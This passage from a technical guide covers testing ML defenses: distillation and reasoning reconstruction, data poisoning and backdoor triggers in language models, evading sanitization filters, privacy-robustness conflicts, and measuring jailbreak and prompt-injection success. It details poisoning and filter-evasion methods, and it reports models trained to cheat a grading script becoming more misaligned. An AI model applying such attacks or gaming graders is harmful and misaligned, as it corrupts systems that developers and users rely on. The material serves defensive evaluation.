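Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether this prevents copying in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They collected reasoning from an open model, summarized it, and trained an "inversion" model to reconstruct the reasoning from the question, summary and answer. They then sent 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173.28. The inversion model wrote reasoning to fit GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and they trained a student model on the result. The table gives results for the student Qwen2.5-7B on a mathematics test and a science and mathematics test.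 GPT-5.4 mini scored 91.4% and 85.1%.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| A weak open model's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reconstructed reasoning, using the weak model | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |
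| Reconstructed reasoning, using DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |

Hiding the reasoning stopped the obvious attack, since training on the answers made the student slightly worse. Reconstructing the reasoning got around this, but the gains were modest. With the weak open model, the student improved by only two to three points over its original scores. With DeepSeek-R1, the student did no better on JEEBench than if it had trained on R1's reasoning without querying GPT-5.4 mini. More queries helped, and with R1 the student's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000. A curve like this is a good way to judge a query limit, because it shows how good a copy an attacker can make with a given number of queries.

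OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to also get the hidden reasoning itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI sends users their model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the operators asked a model in another conversation to decrypt it. OpenAI did not report how often this worked. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies then fixed them. Testers should therefore check every route by which information meant to be hidden leaves the system, including encrypted copies.

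### Query limits and networks of accounts

A limit on queries per account works only if the attacker can't easily get more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of about 670 per account. Resellers ran many of the accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

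Later campaigns were spread even more thinly. In the July campaign against OpenAI, about 16,000 requests came from over 4,000 users, or roughly four each. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic also accused Moonshot of relaying nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. That would average five or six requests a day per account, well within ordinary use.

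Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of similar prompts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends such detection and advises companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. To test this measure, a red team could train one student model on altered answers and another on normal ones, then compare their accuracy. Because distillers are rare, however, most flagged accounts could belong to ordinary customers, who would get worse answers without knowing it. According to the advisory, distillers also already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

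The evidence for these campaigns comes mostly from the companies that say they were targets and from the US government. Moonshot has denied distilling its Kimi K3 model from others, and China's government rejects the accusations. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later in 2025. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved.

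Some copying involves no queries by the copier. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A query limit can't stop this, because the model has already answered those queries for ordinary customers.

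## Poisoned training data

A poisoning attack happens before training, so a red team has to train a new model to test a defense rather than send inputs to a finished one. The team poisons the data, runs the defense, trains the model, and then measures its accuracy on ordinary inputs and how often the attacker gets the intended result. In a backdoor attack, the pattern that activates the backdoor is called a trigger.

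In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) trained three models for each comparison: one on clean data, one on poisoned data, and one on the same poisoned data with a defense. The second model shows whether the attack works without the defense. They used a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to classify short texts as positive or negative. They inserted a meaningless string as the trigger in some of the 67,349 training texts and changed the labels of those texts to the attacker's choice.

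With 67 poisoned texts and no defense, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.3%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer who checked accuracy alone would not have noticed the attack. With six poisoned texts, the ASR averaged 19.2% but ranged from 2.1% to 33.9% over five runs, so testers need to repeat the training.

### Filters that remove unusual records

This test used ONION as the defense. ONION uses a language model to find words that seem out of place and deletes them from both the training data and later inputs. It lowered the attack success rate to about 8% for every amount of poison and reduced accuracy by up to two points. ONION removed the trigger every time, so the remaining 8% were probably ordinary mistakes. But the trigger was a meaningless string, which is easy for ONION to find. An attacker who knew about ONION could use a common phrase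 instead, and this static test doesn't show whether ONION would still work.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, adapted their attacks to five filters. Each filter gives every training record a score for how unusual it is and discards the top 5% of each class:

- **Centroid** measures the distance from the average of the record's class.
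- **Slab** measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages.
- **Loss** trains a model on all the data and measures how badly it fits the record.
- **SVD** finds the main directions in which the data vary and measures how far the record lies outside them.
- **Nearest neighbors** measures the distance to the record's fifth-nearest neighbor.

An attacker can make a strange record look normal by adding copies of it. Six identical records each have five neighbors at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbor filter keeps them all, however far they are from everything else. Copies also help against the loss and SVD filters, which adjust to fit a cluster of similar records. If the developer deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering doesn't weaken the attack on two common types of linear classifier,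 under mild conditions on the filter, because copies of just two poisoned records can produce any model that many different ones can.

A few copies barely move a class average, so evading the centroid and slab filters takes a different method. The attacker treats the filters as a constraint, much as PGD treats the perturbation budget, and looks for

max L(θ_P; test data) over all sets P of poisoned records inside F

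where F is the region that the filters accept and θ_P stands for the parameters that training on the clean data and P produces. One way to search is to move the poisoned records in the direction that raises the test loss, return them to F, and repeat. This is slow, because the attacker has to estimate how each change would affect training. A faster method starts by choosing a bad model, one that fits the training data well but makes many mistakes on the test data, and then looks for records in F that would lead training toward it. On a set of Enron emails, the slow method took 286 minutes to raise a spam filter's error rate to 17%, and the fast one took 27 seconds.

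When the poison amounted to 3% of the clean data (about 124 emails for Enron), the strongest attack raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever of the five filters the developer used. The filters discarded more records than the attacker had added, but most of those were clean. An earlier version of the attack, which was not adapted to the loss filter, raised the error rate to only 10.0% against it.

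The filters worked better on some other data. The attacks hardly affected a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, and raised the error rate on photos of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The loss filter became much more effective when the developer used a loss function or optimizer the attacker didn't expect. All the classifiers were linear. Some of the poisoned "emails" were lists of word counts that might not match any readable text, so a person might have noticed them.

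### How much poison a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in a language model's training data matters much more than their share. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and hundreds of random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

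The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. They saw no successful attack with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

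Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, adding clean data made little difference to the attack success rate. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, how often the model behaves normally when a prompt contains a string that only resembles the trigger. It stayed high, so a tester who didn't know the exact trigger would be unlikely to find the backdoor.

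A filter with a high detection rate may therefore not be enough. If it catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs 25,000 to get 250 through, and those 25,000 would be only about 0.016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoned documents that contain random tokens should be easy to detect, but those for a subtler backdoor could look more like ordinary text.

The experiments covered fairly simple behaviors and used models of up to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than leading models. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Testers should therefore measure the attack success rate after all training is complete.

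### The differential privacy bound for several records

Because differentially private training limits the effect of any one record, it also limits what one poisoned record can do. As with a patient's many visits to a hospital, the limit is looser for several records together. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, give the general rule. If the poisoned dataset D′ differs from the clean dataset D in k records, then

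P[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

In effect, ε becomes kε.

Suppose ε = 1, the attacker poisons ten records, and S is the set of models with the attacker's backdoor. Ignoring δ, the poisoning can multiply the probability of producing a model in S by at most e^10, or about 22,000. If training on clean data would produce such a model once in a million runs, one poisoned record could raise the probability to at most 2.7 in a million, and ten could raise it to at most 2.2%. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the δ term adds 12.8 percentage points to the bound for ten records. If the probability on clean data were one in 10,000, the bound for ten records would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

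Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derive a lower bound on the number of records an attacker must poison. The attacker tries to minimize a loss, such as the squared distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. If δ = 0, poisoning k records can reduce the attacker's expected loss by at most a factor of e^(kε), so reducing it by a factor of τ takes at least ln(τ)/ε records. A hundredfold reduction takes at least five records when ε = 1 and at least 47 when ε = 0.1.

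An attacker who can publish web pages could easily reach these numbers. VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each training sequence would let 250 poisoned sequences change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of e^500, so it guarantees no meaningful protection against an attack of the size that Souly and colleagues tested.

### Private training in practice

Private training can resist poisoning much better than this bound suggests. Waheed and colleagues repeated their backdoor test with DP-SGD:

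| Poisoned texts | ASR, no defense | ASR, ε = 8 | ASR, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

For 67 poisoned texts and ε = 1, the bound allows a factor of e^67, a 30-digit number, yet DP-SGD stopped nearly the whole attack. With 3,367 poisoned texts, DP-SGD was almost useless. A tester who tried only one of these amounts could have concluded either that DP-SGD works well against the attack or that it barely helps, depending on the amount.

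The model with ε = 8 resisted the backdoor nearly as well as the one with ε = 1 and was about four to six points more accurate. This fits an earlier analysis, cited by Waheed and colleagues, that attributes the protection to gradient clipping alone. Clipping limits the effect of a few unusual records, but the effects of thousands of records that push the model in the same direction can still add up.

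Attackers can adapt their poison to clipping. Jagielski and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor had little measurable effect on a model trained with clipping, even without noise. They then designed poison that pushes the model in the direction where the clean data vary least, so even a small effect is detectable. On photos of clothing, the resulting lower bounds on ε were on average 3.8 times as high as with an ordinary backdoor. Their attack only had to make poisoned models distinguishable from clean ones, which is easier than planting a useful backdoor. Still, Waheed and colleagues did not adapt their attack to clipping, so their results may overstate DP-SGD's protection.

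Even adapted attacks have fallen well short of the theoretical limit. On shopping records, Jagielski and colleagues found a lower bound of 0.46 on ε for a model with a proven ε of 4. Ma and colleagues' attacks on small private models grew stronger as more records were poisoned, but they also fell short of the limit. As in privacy audits, stronger attacks might close some of the gap.

Some research that Waheed and colleagues cite found differentially private models more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, report that the outcome depends on the training settings and the number of poisoned records. In their tests, PATE resisted the attacks. This private method trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on labels for a final model. They attribute its resistance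 to this division, since a few poisoned records can affect only a few teachers.

### Poison that looks harmless

Developers of language models also screen training data for harmful content. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A dataset's effect may also depend on the rest of the training data, so judging it by itself can be misleading.

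Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poison stronger. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses made up entirely of numbers, so a filter would have found no German in them. After training on 5,000 of these lists, a fresh copy of the model never answered ordinary questions in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

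Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so training can link German to the task, which ordinary questions don't involve. The clean lists contain the same task without the hidden influence of the German instruction, so training links German to the name instead. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when a question contains the trigger is

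L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

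The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on simple tasks, under a system prompt that said the only goal was to pass the grading script. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up 20% of the training data and the rest were normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate was 15.7% with the grading-script prompt and 4.5% with the ordinary one. These figures use the worst point in each training run, so they may be somewhat high.

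In training sets of 30,000 number lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none of them were. A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a test model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor. Mixing the dataset with the planned training data in several proportions is safer.

Clarke and colleagues used small models, and the effect usually appeared only when the clean data resembled the poison. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German. Removing the names from all the training examples also eliminated the effect. They suggest removing other features that identify a source, such as distinctive templates, before combining datasets, but have not tested this as a defense.

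## How one defense changes a model's exposure to other attacks

Developers use differentially private training to protect individual records, but it can also stop some backdoors. Adversarial training, however, usually makes membership inference easier, so a hospital that trains its classifier to withstand altered scans may reveal more about whose scans it trained on. A red team that tried only evasion attacks would miss this privacy risk.

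### Testing defenses alone and together

To measure the side effects of two defenses, a tester trains four versions of a model with the same architecture and data: one with no defense, one with each defense alone, and one with both. The tester then runs every attack on every version.

Results for the undefended model and for each defense alone don't determine how a model with both defenses will perform. Suppose membership inference has a TPR of 8% on the undefended model, 24% with adversarial training and 1% with DP-SGD. With both defenses, the TPR might stay near 1% because the noise hides the extra leakage from adversarial training. It might also be much higher if the developer had to reduce the noise to make adversarial training work.

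Testers should adapt the attacks to each version of the model. For LiRA, all the reference models should have the same defense as the target, which takes a lot of compute when that defense is adversarial training. Testers should also tune each version separately and report its accuracy on clean data, because a model that has learned less can also leak less.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

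In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) attacked models trained with one of six defenses. Three of the defenses were forms of adversarial training, and the other three minimized a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The basic attack applied a threshold to the model's confidence in the correct label. An adapted version first altered the image with PGD, then checked the model's confidence on the altered image.

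On CIFAR-10, the better of the two attacks was right 57.4% of the time for an ordinary model and 75.7% for one trained with PGD at r = 8. The robust model resisted adversarial changes mainly on its own training images, correctly labeling 96.1% of those when altered but only 46.6% of altered new images. The gap attack, which relies only on whether the model's labels are correct, would therefore be right about 74.7% of the time on altered images. It is nearly useless on such images against the ordinary model because that model mislabels almost all of them, whether or not they come from its training set.

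Song and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives each training image more influence on the model, because it teaches the model to give the same answer throughout a small region around the image. To test this, they removed ten training images, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence in the correct labels of those images changed. They did this six times, and the changes were larger with adversarial training. The test covered only 60 images, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

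A second experiment fits the same explanation. When Song and colleagues adversarially perturbed only half of the training images, the basic attack was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% when they perturbed all of them. Smaller perturbation budgets also led to less leakage.

Robust models sometimes leak less than ordinary ones. On pictures of clothing, the three defenses with provable limits lowered the attack's accuracy from 57.1% to at most 52.7%. But these models fit their training data poorly, with only 75% to 90% accuracy on it. When the researchers used one of these defenses to train a model on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which the network could fit, the model again leaked more than an ordinary one.

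Robustness and privacy can also improve together. Adding a penalty for treating clean and attacked images differently raised the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained clothing classifier from 68.1% to 78.7% and lowered the accuracy of the adapted privacy attack from 64.5% to 51.5%. Clean accuracy fell by about four points.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

Song and colleagues measured only average accuracy. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with LiRA, using 128 models for each training method. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. AWP is a variation that also perturbs the model's weights during training.

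| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Robust accuracy, r = 8 | LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| PGD | 99.2% | 82.2% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| TRADES | 96.2% | 80.0% | 45.2% | 17.9% |
| PGD with AWP | 93.2% | 82.6% | 45.9% | 10.6% |
| TRADES with AWP | 91.9% | 80.5% | 48.8% | 12.4% |

All four robust models leaked more than the ordinary one, but the least robust of the four leaked the most. Leakage roughly followed how well each model fit its training images, which agrees with the 2019 results. The robust accuracies come from a 20-step PGD attack, so AutoAttack might lower them and change their order.

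Li and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-100, adversarial training mostly increased the exposure of images that an ordinary model had not memorized. Unusual images were already so exposed that it made little difference to them. Canaries that imitate the most exposed record might therefore show almost no change, so testers should also measure leakage on random records.

The effect may be smaller for well-tuned models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA loses much of its advantage when developers take steps against overfitting or start from a pretrained model. It also finds that the records LiRA flags at very low FPRs change considerably between runs, although its overall ranking of records remains informative. Developers can also try to reduce the leakage directly. *DeMem* (2024) presents an addition to PGD training and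 TRADES meant to reduce memorization, and reports that it improves privacy while preserving robustness.

### Reconstructing faces

In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (July 2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer also link robustness to leakage but reject memorization as the cause. They studied model inversion, in which an attacker with the weights of a face recognition model tries to reconstruct the face of each person the model recognizes. The attacker searches an image generator's outputs for a face that the model confidently labels as the target. The attack succeeds if a separate classifier also identifies that face as the target.

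Two of their experiments count against memorization as an explanation. In one, they scrambled the labels, so the model could only fit them by memorizing them. It memorized 99.6% of them, and the reconstructions failed. In the other, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training image. The attack still succeeded for 59.2% of people, compared with 63.4% for a model of similar accuracy trained on whole images.

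One proposed explanation is that reconstruction depends on which features a model uses. Some features, such as the shape of a face, are visible to people and survive small changes to the image. Others, called non-robust features, predict the label well but are invisible to people, and tiny changes destroy them. A model that relies on non-robust features is easy to fool, but it gives an attacker little information for reconstructing a recognizable face.

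Existing defenses against model inversion are consistent with this explanation. TL-DMI, for example, reduced the attack's success rate from 88.2% to 19.0%. It also reduced robust accuracy from 89.9% to zero at a perturbation budget of about 0.13 on the 0-to-255 scale, far below the usual budget of 8.

To test the cause directly, the researchers reversed adversarial training. Their method finds a tiny change that makes the model mistake person A for person B, and then trains the model to label the altered image as B. In symbols, it minimizes

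L(θ; x, y) + λ · min over ‖d‖ ≤ r of L(θ; x + d, y′)

where y′ is the wrong label and λ sets the weight of the second term. In a comparison of ten models, half of them trained this way, the attack's success rate was 84% without the method and 6.5% with it. The three inversion attacks in the study already existed, so an attack designed around this training might do better.

Torp and colleagues agree with Song and colleagues that robust models tend to leak more about their training data. Their explanations differ, but they concern different kinds of leak. Membership inference tests whether one record was in the training data, while inversion recovers the general appearance of a person who may be in many training images. The model with scrambled labels resisted reconstruction, but an attacker who knew those labels could tell members from non-members more than 99% of the time, just by checking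 whether the model reproduced them. Memorization can therefore be the main cause of membership leakage and have almost no bearing on inversion. The paper's title is broader than its evidence, and a model trained to resist inversion still needs a membership test.

### Private training and evasion

Differentially private training can make a model easier to fool, and early studies disagreed about whether it could also make a model more robust. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that it generally reduced robustness. But when they raised DP-SGD's clipping limit c far enough, accuracy under FGSM stopped falling as the perturbation budget grew, and it leveled off higher for larger c. They suggested that the added noise helped the model learn.

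Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested differentially private models on MNIST, using two small networks, four noise levels σ and clipping limits c from 1 to 10. On one network, PGD's success rate leveled off short of 100% after about ten steps when c was 10 and σ was 2 or 3. With less noise (σ = 1.3) and c at 1 or 3, the private model seemed at least as robust as the ordinary one. On the other network, the ordinary model was more robust than every private one.

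The plateau suggested gradient masking, so Boenisch and colleagues also used an attack that needs only the model's final label. The results did not support the idea that private training had made the models more robust, and they concluded that some DP-SGD settings mask gradients by accident. They also found that adversarial images made on ordinary models fooled private models more often than images made on private models fooled ordinary ones, so an attacker may not need access to the private model.

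These results also show why ε is a poor measure of robustness. The privacy guarantee depends on σ, not c, so raising c from 1 to 10 leaves ε unchanged but makes the noise ten times as large. If most gradients are much shorter than 10, the higher limit adds far more noise than useful signal. Two models with the same ε can therefore differ a lot in how easily an attacker fools them.

Torp and colleagues cite work by Yuan Zhang and Zhiqi Bu showing that differentially private models can be robust. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) attribute such results to training on some public data first and choosing suitable privacy settings.

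### Predicting conflicts between defenses

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Eleven defenses make 55 pairs, and each pair needs several training runs. Duddu and colleagues therefore developed Def\Con, a short series of questions that predicts whether two defenses will work together without any training. Suppose the developer applies defense A first and then defense B:

1. Do both act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If so, they conflict if B changes the whole model or all of the training data, because B will probably undo A's work. Otherwise they are compatible.
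2. If they act at different stages, does A make use of a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
3. If A does use a weakness, does B reduce that weakness, even unintentionally? If so, they conflict. Otherwise they are compatible.

For example, a company might want a way to prove that someone has copied its model. Before training, it adds a white square to some images and gives them a label of its choice. If a rival's model also gives that label to images with the square, it is probably a copy. The company then trains its model with DP-SGD to protect its customers' records. The two defenses act at different stages, so the second question applies. The white square works as a watermark by creating a backdoor, and DP-SGD weakens backdoors, so Def\Con predicts a conflict, which earlier experiments had also found.

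Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, under which defenses are compatible whenever they act at different stages. On eight pairs from earlier papers, Def\Con was right about seven and the simpler rule about four. They then tested 30 new pairs on pictures of clothing and faces. Def\Con's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs and on conflicting pairs) was 86%, and the simpler rule's was 36%. The 30 new pairs are the fairer test because the researchers had used earlier results to refine the method.

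Def\Con made one wrong prediction among the eight pairs, which was that DP-SGD would weaken a dataset watermark. The earlier study had used subtle watermarks that resembled ordinary data, and these survived. A prediction for a type of defense can therefore be wrong for a particular version of it.

Def\Con also predicts a conflict between adversarial training and DP-SGD, since both change the whole model during training. Duddu and colleagues did not test this pair or the nine others in which both defenses act during training. They cite researchers who combined adversarial training and DP-SGD in a single algorithm without breaking the privacy guarantee, and others who found that combining them worsened generalization.

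Def\Con tests only whether each defense still protects against the risk it was designed for. It doesn't consider the model's accuracy or check for new leaks. For DP-SGD, the researchers measured success by ε, which wouldn't show whether adversarial training had made membership inference easier within the privacy guarantee.

Combining adversarial training with differential privacy can also make the privacy guarantee wrong. Some forms of adversarial training use both the original image and an altered copy. If the program clips each gradient separately to a maximum norm of c, one person's record can move the sum by 2c instead of c, so the noise is only half as large as the proof requires. Adding the two gradients before clipping keeps the limit at c. The kind of test that Cebere and colleagues ran on privacy libraries could catch this error.

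## Counting and comparing attack results

One defense can have a lower attack success rate (ASR) than another because it works better or because the testers counted differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that published comparisons often fail to separate these explanations. The paper treats an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a goal drawn from a certain set, as judged by a certain standard. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each test estimates its probability accurately. In practice, the tests have to match in their goals, attempts, access, computing budget and judging.

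In one paper, a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation had an attack success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG collected only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

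Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B 160 unaltered harmful requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% with about as many tries, though with a different judge. A new attack should therefore have to outperform repeating the unaltered requests.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) gives a baseline of plain requests the same number of queries as the attacks. Across six models, the average attack success rate of plain requests rose from 22.67% with five queries to 36.83% with 80. On Vicuna, an older open model, plain requests succeeded for 98% of goals within 80 queries, while the search attack TAP succeeded for only 75%. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded for 36% and plain requests for 11%. TAP also has to run an attacker model and a judge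 model, so it uses more compute than plain requests for the same number of queries.

Some requests used to test attacks may not be harmful. One of the 160 "harmful" requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Complying with the other nine is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

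### Attempts and scenarios

In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and safety. In one test, the model operated a computer while Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, planted instructions in what the model saw. When the model used extended thinking, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. Additional safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

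If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 86% by the tenth attempt and almost exactly 100% long before the 200th. The measured figure after 200 attempts was lower, at 78.6%, because some scenarios were much harder than others. Attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the 14 scenarios and failed all 200 times in the other three. The success rate in those 11 must have averaged about 23% per attempt.

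Models can also rank differently by attack success rate per attempt than by rate per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives newer results for computer use, again from 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, while five succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore has a lower rate per attempt but a higher rate per scenario, though Anthropic rightly treats differences this small as noise.

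The number of attempts matters even more when the attacker can learn from failures. In the ICML 2026 version of their benchmark paper, Jain and colleagues report attack success rates of 0–1% when they score only the attacker's first turn and 8.3–19.0% when they allow 15 rounds.

### Changes in the attacker, the system and the benchmark

The September card also has results from two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table covers models with thinking enabled and without the extra safeguard that inspects tool outputs for injections.

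| Model | Older attacker, attempts | Older attacker, scenarios | Newer attacker, attempts | Newer attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 at first looked more robust than Fable 5.1 and then much less robust, although neither model had changed. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the test scenarios, which real attackers can rarely do, so the absolute rates probably overstate the danger.

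The Fable 5.1 figures also cover more than one model. When a classifier detects a request that might involve hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. In the newer test it answered about 64%, including every request that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a success, though these may have been easier cases. Customers need the rate for the whole system, but researchers need the rate for each model to tell whether Fable 5.1's training worked.

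Changes to a benchmark can look like changes in a model. The July card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reported an ASR of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. Claude Opus 4.5's ASR within 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark was 63% in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The February card reported 16.5%, after Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors and Anthropic had stopped reporting injections by the user.

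On the enlarged benchmark, Fable 5.1 had an ASR of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2% with 15, and most others had between 24% and 53%. However, all of these attacks were static. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

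Few developers publish enough for such comparisons. In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and only Anthropic's showed how much more often attacks succeed with repeated attempts.

### Errors in automated judges

Most large tests use a program or another model to decide which attacks succeeded. If α is the true success rate, and the judge has a true positive rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR, the expected measured rate is

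ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time about each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes for the first model, but 90% and 30% for the second. Testers should therefore report the judge's error rates for each model and each type of attack, not just its overall accuracy.

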